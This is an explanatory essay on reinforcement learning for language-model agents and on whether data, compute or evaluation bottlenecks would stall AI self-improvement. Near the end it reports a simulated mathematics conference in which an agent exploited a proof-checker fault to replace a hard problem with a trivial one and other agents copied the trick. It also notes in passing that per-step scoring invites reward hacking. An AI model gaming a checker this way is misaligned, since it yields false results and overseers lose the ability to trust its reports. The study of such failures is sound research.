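### Sharing out the credit

One remedy is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict from the situation so far how likely the attempt is to succeed. The credit for a step is then the change in that prediction:

credit = V(situation after the step) − V(situation before it)

If opening the right file raises a critic's estimate of the chance of success from 20% to 60%, that step receives 0.4 in credit even if the agent fails later. *GraphHCA* (2026) argues that a critic the size of a language model takes a lot of compute and is hard to train when successes are rare. But Khatri and colleagues cite VAPO, a 2025 method that trains its critic in advance and outperformed GRPO on long chains of reasoning.

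*GraphHCA* assigns credit without a critic by comparing the probability of success from the agent's situation before and after each step. The reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability, so a rise from 20% to 60% gives a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. This probably works best where attempts often pass through the same situations, as in a text game with a few rooms. Two attempts to repair a large program may have no situations in common after the first few steps.

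*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead assigns credit by working backwards from the outcome. If the model gives an action a higher probability when given the information that the attempt succeeded, the action probably contributed to the success. The calculation needs an extra pass through the model, which made this the slowest method in *GraphHCA*'s comparison, at about 10 seconds.

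Fine-grained credit is also noisier, because fewer attempts provide evidence about any one step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for the step, weighting them according to how unlikely the model's own response was. This method had the highest average success rate of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The tests used models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and both tasks are far shorter than a day of programming.

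*Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries that agents write when their context fills up. The model cites the turns it considers most important. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts, then gives the cited turns extra weight. This method beat the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. The final score still comes from outside the model, which limits the damage if the model cites the wrong turns.

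A developer can also train a separate model to score each step. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that outcome scores take little compute but give a weak training signal, while scoring each step uses compute that could go into more attempts. Scoring every step also creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

Written feedback can be much more specific than a number. The output of a failed test might show that a function returned 11 instead of 10, which suggests a counting error. Self-distillation can turn such feedback into a target for every token. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) lists hints, feedback and verifier output among the information a teacher might receive. Results so far are mixed, as SDPO's quick gains and later losses showed.

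A stronger model, if one exists, can also act as the teacher. The student then gets thousands of targets from each answer, but *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns against counting each target as independent information, because many tokens lead to nearly the same change in the weights and other changes reflect quirks of a single answer.

### What more compute buys

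The information argument doesn't say how quickly a real model improves. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that question, mostly with an 8-billion-weight model and mathematics problems. They found that the success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve in compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if R₀ = 0.25, A = 0.65, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.7, doubling the compute from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours raises the success rate by 0.11, while doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 adds only 0.005.

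The ScaleRL recipe combines the best existing techniques. In a 100,000 GPU-hour training run with this recipe, a curve fitted to the first half predicted a performance ceiling of 0.645, and the model levelled off at about 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

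| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, mixture-of-experts model | Much higher | Overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| CISPO instead of DAPO | Higher in the basic recipe, similar in ScaleRL | Faster |
| Continuous generation instead of separate rounds | About the same | Much faster |
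| Different ways of normalising the advantages | About the same | About the same |

DAPO and CISPO are variants of GRPO's update. DAPO drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO keeps the token and caps its influence. In the table, longer attempts and larger batches perform worse early on but better later, so a laboratory that compared recipes after a few thousand GPU-hours could choose the wrong one.

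The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer greatly raised the basic recipe's ceiling, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model in the complete recipe. Most single changes to the complete recipe affected its speed more than its ceiling.

ScaleRL's main forecast covered only a doubling of compute, far less than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, and only problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Mathematics scores followed the predictions closely, but coding and planning scores followed them less reliably. An S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted the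 first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

The result of RL also depends heavily on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, then trained some of them with RL on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. A billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For a chess model with 20 million weights, the share of compute that had to go to RL for the best results rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. For comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning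 model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in compute. If this holds for other tasks, developers could use small runs to choose the settings for a large one, as they already do in pretraining.

### New abilities or better odds

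A ceiling of 0.65 raises the question of whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more consistent. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If an attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

averaged over all problems. Suppose a base model, the model before RL, solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate has risen from 5.5% to 45%, but with 1,000 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

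*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with RL to their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Across several model families, the RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. The paper concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, whereas distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from a teacher model.

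ProRL, an NVIDIA project from the same year, disputed this. It trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. It also measured success over many attempts, and reported that the trained model solved some problems that its base model did not.

Both findings can be right. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding test. RL therefore seems to help most at large k when the base model rarely succeeds and the training favours methods the task needs.

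They also compared the methods the two models used on 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of 16 answers from the base model. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search. These results are weaker evidence of novelty than they seem, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

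But pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because a wrong argument can end in a right answer. Every answer on AIME, a mathematics competition that both sides use, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which checking the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between base and trained models. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating success at large k as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

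Chess avoids the problem of lucky guesses because researchers can estimate how likely the model is to play each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move that had started with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This explains why pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models even though they solved more puzzles on the first attempt.

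Even a move with a 5% probability was already possible, and a language model gives some tiny probability to every string of text. In the strictest sense, RL never makes an impossible output possible, so the dispute is about how rare a success can be and still count as an ability. Suppose a solution needs three insights and the model finds each one 1% of the time. It succeeds in one attempt in a million, so RL will almost never have a success to reinforce. If easier problems first teach the model to find each insight half the time, one attempt in eight succeeds. Each stage of training only raised the probability of something the model could already do, but in practice the model has gained a new ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, or planned sequence of tasks, can give a model abilities that its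 base model lacked in this practical sense.

### Loss of variety

RL depends on the model trying different things, yet training tends to make its attempts more alike. Suppose it solves a problem by a common method in 40% of attempts, by a rarer method in 10%, and fails in the rest. Both methods earn the same reward, but the common one gets reinforced four times as often. In a simple model with one adjustable score per method, the logarithm of the ratio between them grows at a rate proportional to

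(0.4 − 0.1) × (1 − success rate).

The more common method therefore keeps gaining share until the model stops failing. A penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, even a very small penalty preserves the original balance between equally valid methods, but without one the most common method takes over completely.

The lost variety matters when the next problem needs the rarer method. If the model uses that method in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 56% chance of including it at least once. If training has reduced the rate to 0.5%, the chance is 8%. In groups that don't include the method, every attempt fails, so all the advantages are zero and the model can't relearn the method from them.

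DAPO loosens the upper limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, to help keep unusual tokens in use. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of raising the probability of whichever actions happened to succeed. Two equally good actions then get equal values, so neither has to displace the other. The paper supports this with theory and experiments on finding paths through networks of points, a much simpler problem than writing software.

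### Loss of plasticity

Even with varied attempts and good rewards, a network that has trained for a very long time may learn more slowly than it once did, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities, and could occur in a network that has forgotten nothing.

The best-known demonstration is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta. They trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Over time, many of the network's units stopped contributing and its weights grew.

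A common type of unit outputs max(0, wx + b). If training pushes b far below zero, the output is zero for every normal input. The gradient through the unit is then zero too, so training can't revive it. Large weights also make learning harder, because a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few of the least useful units new random weights. This kept their networks able to learn.

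*What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that some researchers object that sharp boundaries between tasks exaggerate the problem, since data in real use usually changes more gradually. The essay adds that weight decay and layers that rescale the network's signals, both standard in language-model training, can substantially reduce the loss.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to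 learn, but every model eventually reached a point after which further training made it harder. They reset the optimiser before every language, so the damage must have been in the weights.

The same thing happened when they mixed all eight languages together from the start, which removes the abrupt changes between languages. They tested this only with the three smallest models. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the 27-million-weight model had become slower at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Abrupt changes may speed up the loss of learning ability, but they can't be its only cause.

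Larger models reach the turning point later. With P weights, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that it comes after

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Using their unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights and about 9 trillion for 7 billion. For 70 billion weights it gives about 60 trillion, four times what Meta used to train Llama 3. Ten times as many weights delay the turning point by a factor of 6.7. A single training run of a large model may therefore end before the problem appears, while a system that never stops training would reach it sooner or later.

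The forecast for 70 billion weights is very rough because the largest model tested was more than 200 times smaller. At the turning point, learning starts to get harder but does not fail. The changes were also small. Before they reversed, the gains from earlier languages were 0.5% in a 53-million-weight model and just over 1.5% in the largest. The paper cites some independent support from earlier research, in which billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

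None of the usual explanations fitted all the models. In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse at learning even after its share of inactive units stopped rising. The average size of the weights sometimes fell while learning got worse, and the behaviour of attention heads changed differently from model to model. Resetting inactive units might therefore help some models without fixing the main fault in others. Stronger weight decay is another possible remedy, although it can raise the pretraining loss.

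### Learning rules found by machine

People designed all the RL methods described so far. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that a computer had found a better rule for learning to play video games. A neural network with weights η took in an agent's experience and produced the targets for updating the agent's weights θ. The search then adjusted this network according to how well the updated agent performed:

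θ′ = θ + update from the rule η

η ← η + step size × ∂J(θ′)/∂η

The second line changes the learning rule in the direction that makes its next update more useful. The search repeated this with many agents playing at once. A rule found on 57 Atari games outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. Rules transferred better when the search included more varied environments. Unlike AlphaZero's learning rule, this one improved with experience.

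The published tests used games and simulated worlds, not language models. Moving the search to language models would take a lot of compute, because judging a learning rule properly requires training an agent for a long time. At the size of ScaleRL's largest run, comparing 1,000 rules would take 100 million GPU-hours. A search could use shorter runs or smaller models, but it might favour rules that make agents learn quickly at first and then level off at low performance.

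## Whether one missing input would stop self-improvement

Even a system with excellent ideas about how to learn might have to wait for chips to test them. Sceptics make similar arguments about data, memory and human judgement. For any input X, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-improvement needs X.
2. Other inputs cannot replace X.
3. The system cannot produce X as fast as it needs it.
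4. Therefore, self-improvement stalls.

"Stalls" could mean that progress stops, slows every year, or continues at a steady rate. The premises are also easier to defend for some inputs than for others.

Every training method needs data, so the first premise holds for data. The second holds only partly, because developers can use compute to get more out of a fixed amount of text and to produce synthetic data. Whether the third holds depends on the subject. A system can write mathematics problems and check its own proofs, but it has no quick way to check a plan for running a company over ten years.

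A system also has to keep what it learns, but its weights do not necessarily have to change during use. Notes, saved histories and periodic retraining each preserve part of what it learns, and the system can produce all of them. If a laboratory retrained its model every six months, a lesson would take three months on average to reach the weights, which would delay self-improvement but not stop it. The argument that weights must change during use is stronger for patterns too faint to put into a note, such as those in companies' annual reports.

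Experiments are harder to replace, because a training method can work in a small model and fail in a large one for reasons nobody foresaw. A system also can't make chips quickly, though better software lets existing chips run more experiments.

Compute can replace human judgement when experiments are cheap. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an AI's. The AI then needs an average of 50 experiments for each success, while the researcher needs 5. The extra 45 experiments cost $4,500 if each one costs $100, which hardly matters, but $450 million if each one costs $10 million.

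Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes between technology that gets more AI research out of each chip and technology that shrinks the human-only share of research tasks. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology shrinks that share by μ%. With μ = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement would cut the share from 30% to 3%. With μ = 0, the share would stay at 30%, and people would eventually limit the pace of research.

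### How well one input replaces another

Economists treat the second premise as a matter of degree. A standard formula for two inputs is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the labour of human and AI researchers, all relative to today. The number ρ measures how easily labour replaces compute. If ρ is zero or more, adding labour can raise the pace without limit. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

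Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, discusses an estimate of ρ = −0.4 for American manufacturing. With that value, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times as fast. The limit is 5.7 times, however much labour is added. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times.

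A ceiling on the pace doesn't stop progress by itself. But ideas tend to get harder to find, so a laboratory that has reached the ceiling will probably slow down.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity ε(Y, X) is the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount by which it improves in a year, and C is the ability of AI systems, acceleration sustains itself when

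ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make new ones easier to find or use up the easy ones. The product covers the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems that then find better algorithms. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ/A. If A doubles and Ȧ less than doubles, the growth rate falls.

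Suppose the first term is 0.4, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises ability by 0.5%. If 1% more ability speeds up improvement by 1.6%, the total is 0.4 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. If 1% more ability speeds up improvement by only 0.8%, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12.

| Total | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
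|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 41.8 | 242 |

If a system fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold, but this takes 20 years instead of 6.

A scarce input weakens the loop by lowering ε(Ȧ, C), because extra ability achieves less when researchers are waiting for something else. In the formula with ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.28% once labour has grown tenfold with no new chips. If the 1.6 in the example falls in the same proportion, it drops to about 0.9 and the total from 1.2 to about 0.86. The total falls below 1 when labour has grown about 3.6-fold, so an acceleration can begin and then end.

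The same thing can happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can make it at most twice as fast, because it would then be using all of the chip's capacity. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

The loop needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research. A system might keep getting better at programming and mathematics while a shortage of data held back its other abilities. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. But better AI earns money, which can buy chips and data that the system can't produce. The simple model leaves out this economic loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower.

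### How close the loop is to the line

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. This calculation assumes that efficiency and effort each triple every year, so the return is 1. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and the calculation assumes that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds the same amount. Each point therefore has to raise the natural logarithm of research effort by 1/6.5 = 0.15, which is an increase in effort of roughly 15%.

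Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true effect of each point may be well below 9%. But the effect could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first ten points had made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the last six had raised that to 4 times, each of the last six would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is increasing.

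The threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress they list is tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so an effect of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

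The calculation also assumes that better algorithms work equally well at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further adds nothing until there is more compute. They point out, however, that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because their compute kept growing. A system with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

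One direct test suggests that the self-improvement loop is still weak. METR paid for increasing amounts of work by AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The test covers one small, heavily optimised program, and more recent agents may do better.

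### Whether experiments set the limit

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per researcher.

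Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour and compute looked like substitutes when they measured raw compute, but when they accounted for the size of the leading AI models, the two looked like complements, so a shortage of compute would limit progress. The versions differ because the leading AI models keep growing. If a laboratory's compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it has ten times the raw compute but can run only as many full-size experiments as before. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

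Davidson had already argued against the second version. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near that size were possible. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, but rapid growth in the number of researchers may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

He also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one.

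Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausible. This is an untested judgement about what extremely capable researchers could do with today's chips. He gave a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

A fixed supply of chips can weaken the loop even if there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use yearly growth rates, expressed as logarithms, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the return is

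1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) = 0.96

If the supply of chips stays fixed, only labour can grow. Labour accounts for a third of the effort, so the return falls to about 0.32, far below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would test the importance of compute more directly than data on past spending can.

Such a test would also have to cover large models. A central question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, a laboratory can replace a few large experiments with many small ones. Time is a separate limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that training each new generation could take months, though Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around this.

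### Whether data would delay acceleration or prevent it

In September 2026, Davidson wrote another essay for Forethought, about data. He accepts that a shortage of data may delay the automation of AI research, because developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement. He argues that once AI can do the research, a lack of data will slow the acceleration without preventing it.

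Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Transformers, developed for text, also work for images and sound. An AI that found a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre could therefore probably use it on other kinds of work. He suggests developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software and video games.

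These examples show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn Go, even though the same algorithm had learned chess. The human brain is a better example, since people learn modern jobs from modest experience. Dwarkesh Patel, whose views Transformer reported before the essay appeared, expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. Transformer also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, which have taken decades partly because safety limits how quickly developers can try new versions. A test on digital tasks would miss this problem because failures there happen quickly and do little harm.

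Davidson then argues that the acceleration doesn't depend on ever more data. Forecasts of it extrapolate improvements in software, which let a model reach the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

But reaching the same level of ability with fewer resources is different from reaching a new level. In the scaling-law example of a model with 70 billion weights, limited data added 0.16 to the loss and limited model size added 0.08. Better algorithms that only allowed a larger model could therefore remove at most 0.08. The argument works only if improvements also get more out of each piece of data. Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho and others believe most past improvements did. Other researchers attribute much of the measured progress to better data, and Davidson accepts that they may be right.

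Future progress would then require data of higher quality than people can supply. So far, developers have mostly collected high-quality data by filtering web pages or paying experts for demonstrations. They can't collect data beyond the level of the best experts this way, so an AI would have to create it by thinking for longer or building harder RL environments. Davidson expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, so each step is still faster than the one before.

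The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If constructing better data became harder at every stage, so that the steps took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long as they would without the handicap, they would take 18, 20.3 and 22.8 months. Progress would then slow down rather than accelerate. The evaluation problem is a reason to expect something like this, because answers may become harder to judge as they go further beyond what people can check. Davidson replies that such an effect should already have slowed software progress in areas where data is close to the level of the best experts. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

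Current models learned about Transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, but a technique that an AI has just invented has no such literature. One paper about it would teach the next model little, because current training needs many varied examples. An AI that matched human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". He expects AI to stop it from slowing progress by writing large numbers of examples or by learning more efficiently.

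This is partly circular, because a more efficient way of learning may itself be a new technique that the AI has trouble understanding. Tom Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at developing new paradigms. He also argued that much of what AI researchers know is unrecorded or depends on studies that nobody has run, so greater sample efficiency wouldn't supply it. Peter McIntyre warned that developers who try to build RL environments too quickly "just produce slop". His warning applies to current methods, and he allows that this could change.

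Davidson would be surprised if problems with data more than doubled the length of the acceleration, though he hasn't measured how large those problems are. He thinks fixed training compute is a more serious threat. If algorithms improve only half as fast without larger training runs, the estimated strength of the feedback loop also halves, and he thinks this could very plausibly prevent the acceleration.

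### Which bottlenecks could block progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence. They consider larger models and groups of cooperating agents as well as self-improvement. They call the importance of each bottleneck an open research question, but indicate which ones they consider more serious.

| Bottleneck | What might counter it | Expected effect |
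|---|---|---|
| Shortage of good data | Synthetic data, simulations, self-play | Slows progress if compute can produce enough data |
| Money, energy and materials | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency | Minor if algorithms drive progress, major if only scale does |
| Limits of neural networks | New components or a new paradigm | Probably slows progress, but could block it |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of AI researchers | Perhaps only a minor slowdown |
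| Inability to form new concepts | Learning from interaction, groups of agents | Could cap a single system near human level |
| Lack of good evaluation | Automated tests and monitoring | Could make self-improvement stall or degenerate |
| Deliberate slowdown | Economic and military competition | Could delay progress or make it politically impossible |

Their view of research difficulty rests partly on evidence from computer chips. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. If only algorithms improve, at threefold a year, this would take about 32 months. But the comparison covers only the thinking part of research, and 18 times as many researchers may also need 18 times as many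 experiments.

Difficulty in forming new concepts is a more speculative bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could derive general relativity. If new concepts have to come from physical experiments, the speed of those experiments would limit progress however fast the AI could think. This limit may matter less in AI research, where many experiments are computer programs.

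They consider an evaluation crisis a serious possibility. In a simulated mathematics conference, an agent discovered that a fault in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. More compute would only have produced more false proofs.

### Trading one obstacle for another

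Progress on one obstacle can make another less serious, but people who argue that a missing input would stop self-improvement usually consider one input at a time. An agent that remembers the layout of a database doesn't have to explore it again, so better memory reduces the experience it needs. Davidson notes that models already learn far more efficiently from examples in their context than from scratch in training. He thinks larger gains would probably require a model to store its internal representations instead of only words. Memory helps less when the model can't yet do anything useful with what it has stored.

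Developers can use compute to generate data where a verifier exists, but the cost depends on how often the model succeeds. If each attempt costs 10 cents and 5% succeed, a correct solution costs $2. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it costs $100, which is still much less than the $1,500 for an expert's ten-hour demonstration in the earlier example. At one success in 100,000 attempts, it costs $10,000, and paying the expert is cheaper. Without a verifier, there is also the cost of recognising a correct answer. Using compute to get more out of existing text can be far more expensive, as it was with the combined models of Kim and colleagues.

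Greater sample efficiency would help with both data and memory. A learner that needed ten examples instead of 10,000 could manage with far fewer expert demonstrations, learn from a single user's experience, and replay less old material when it learned something new. But it might still forget, as the two-weight model did after a single new example.

Most of the current ways to make up for a missing input use more compute, so they help least when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory couldn't get more chips, it would have to give less compute to those experiments, the final training runs or its customers in order to generate synthetic data, use longer contexts or retrain more often.
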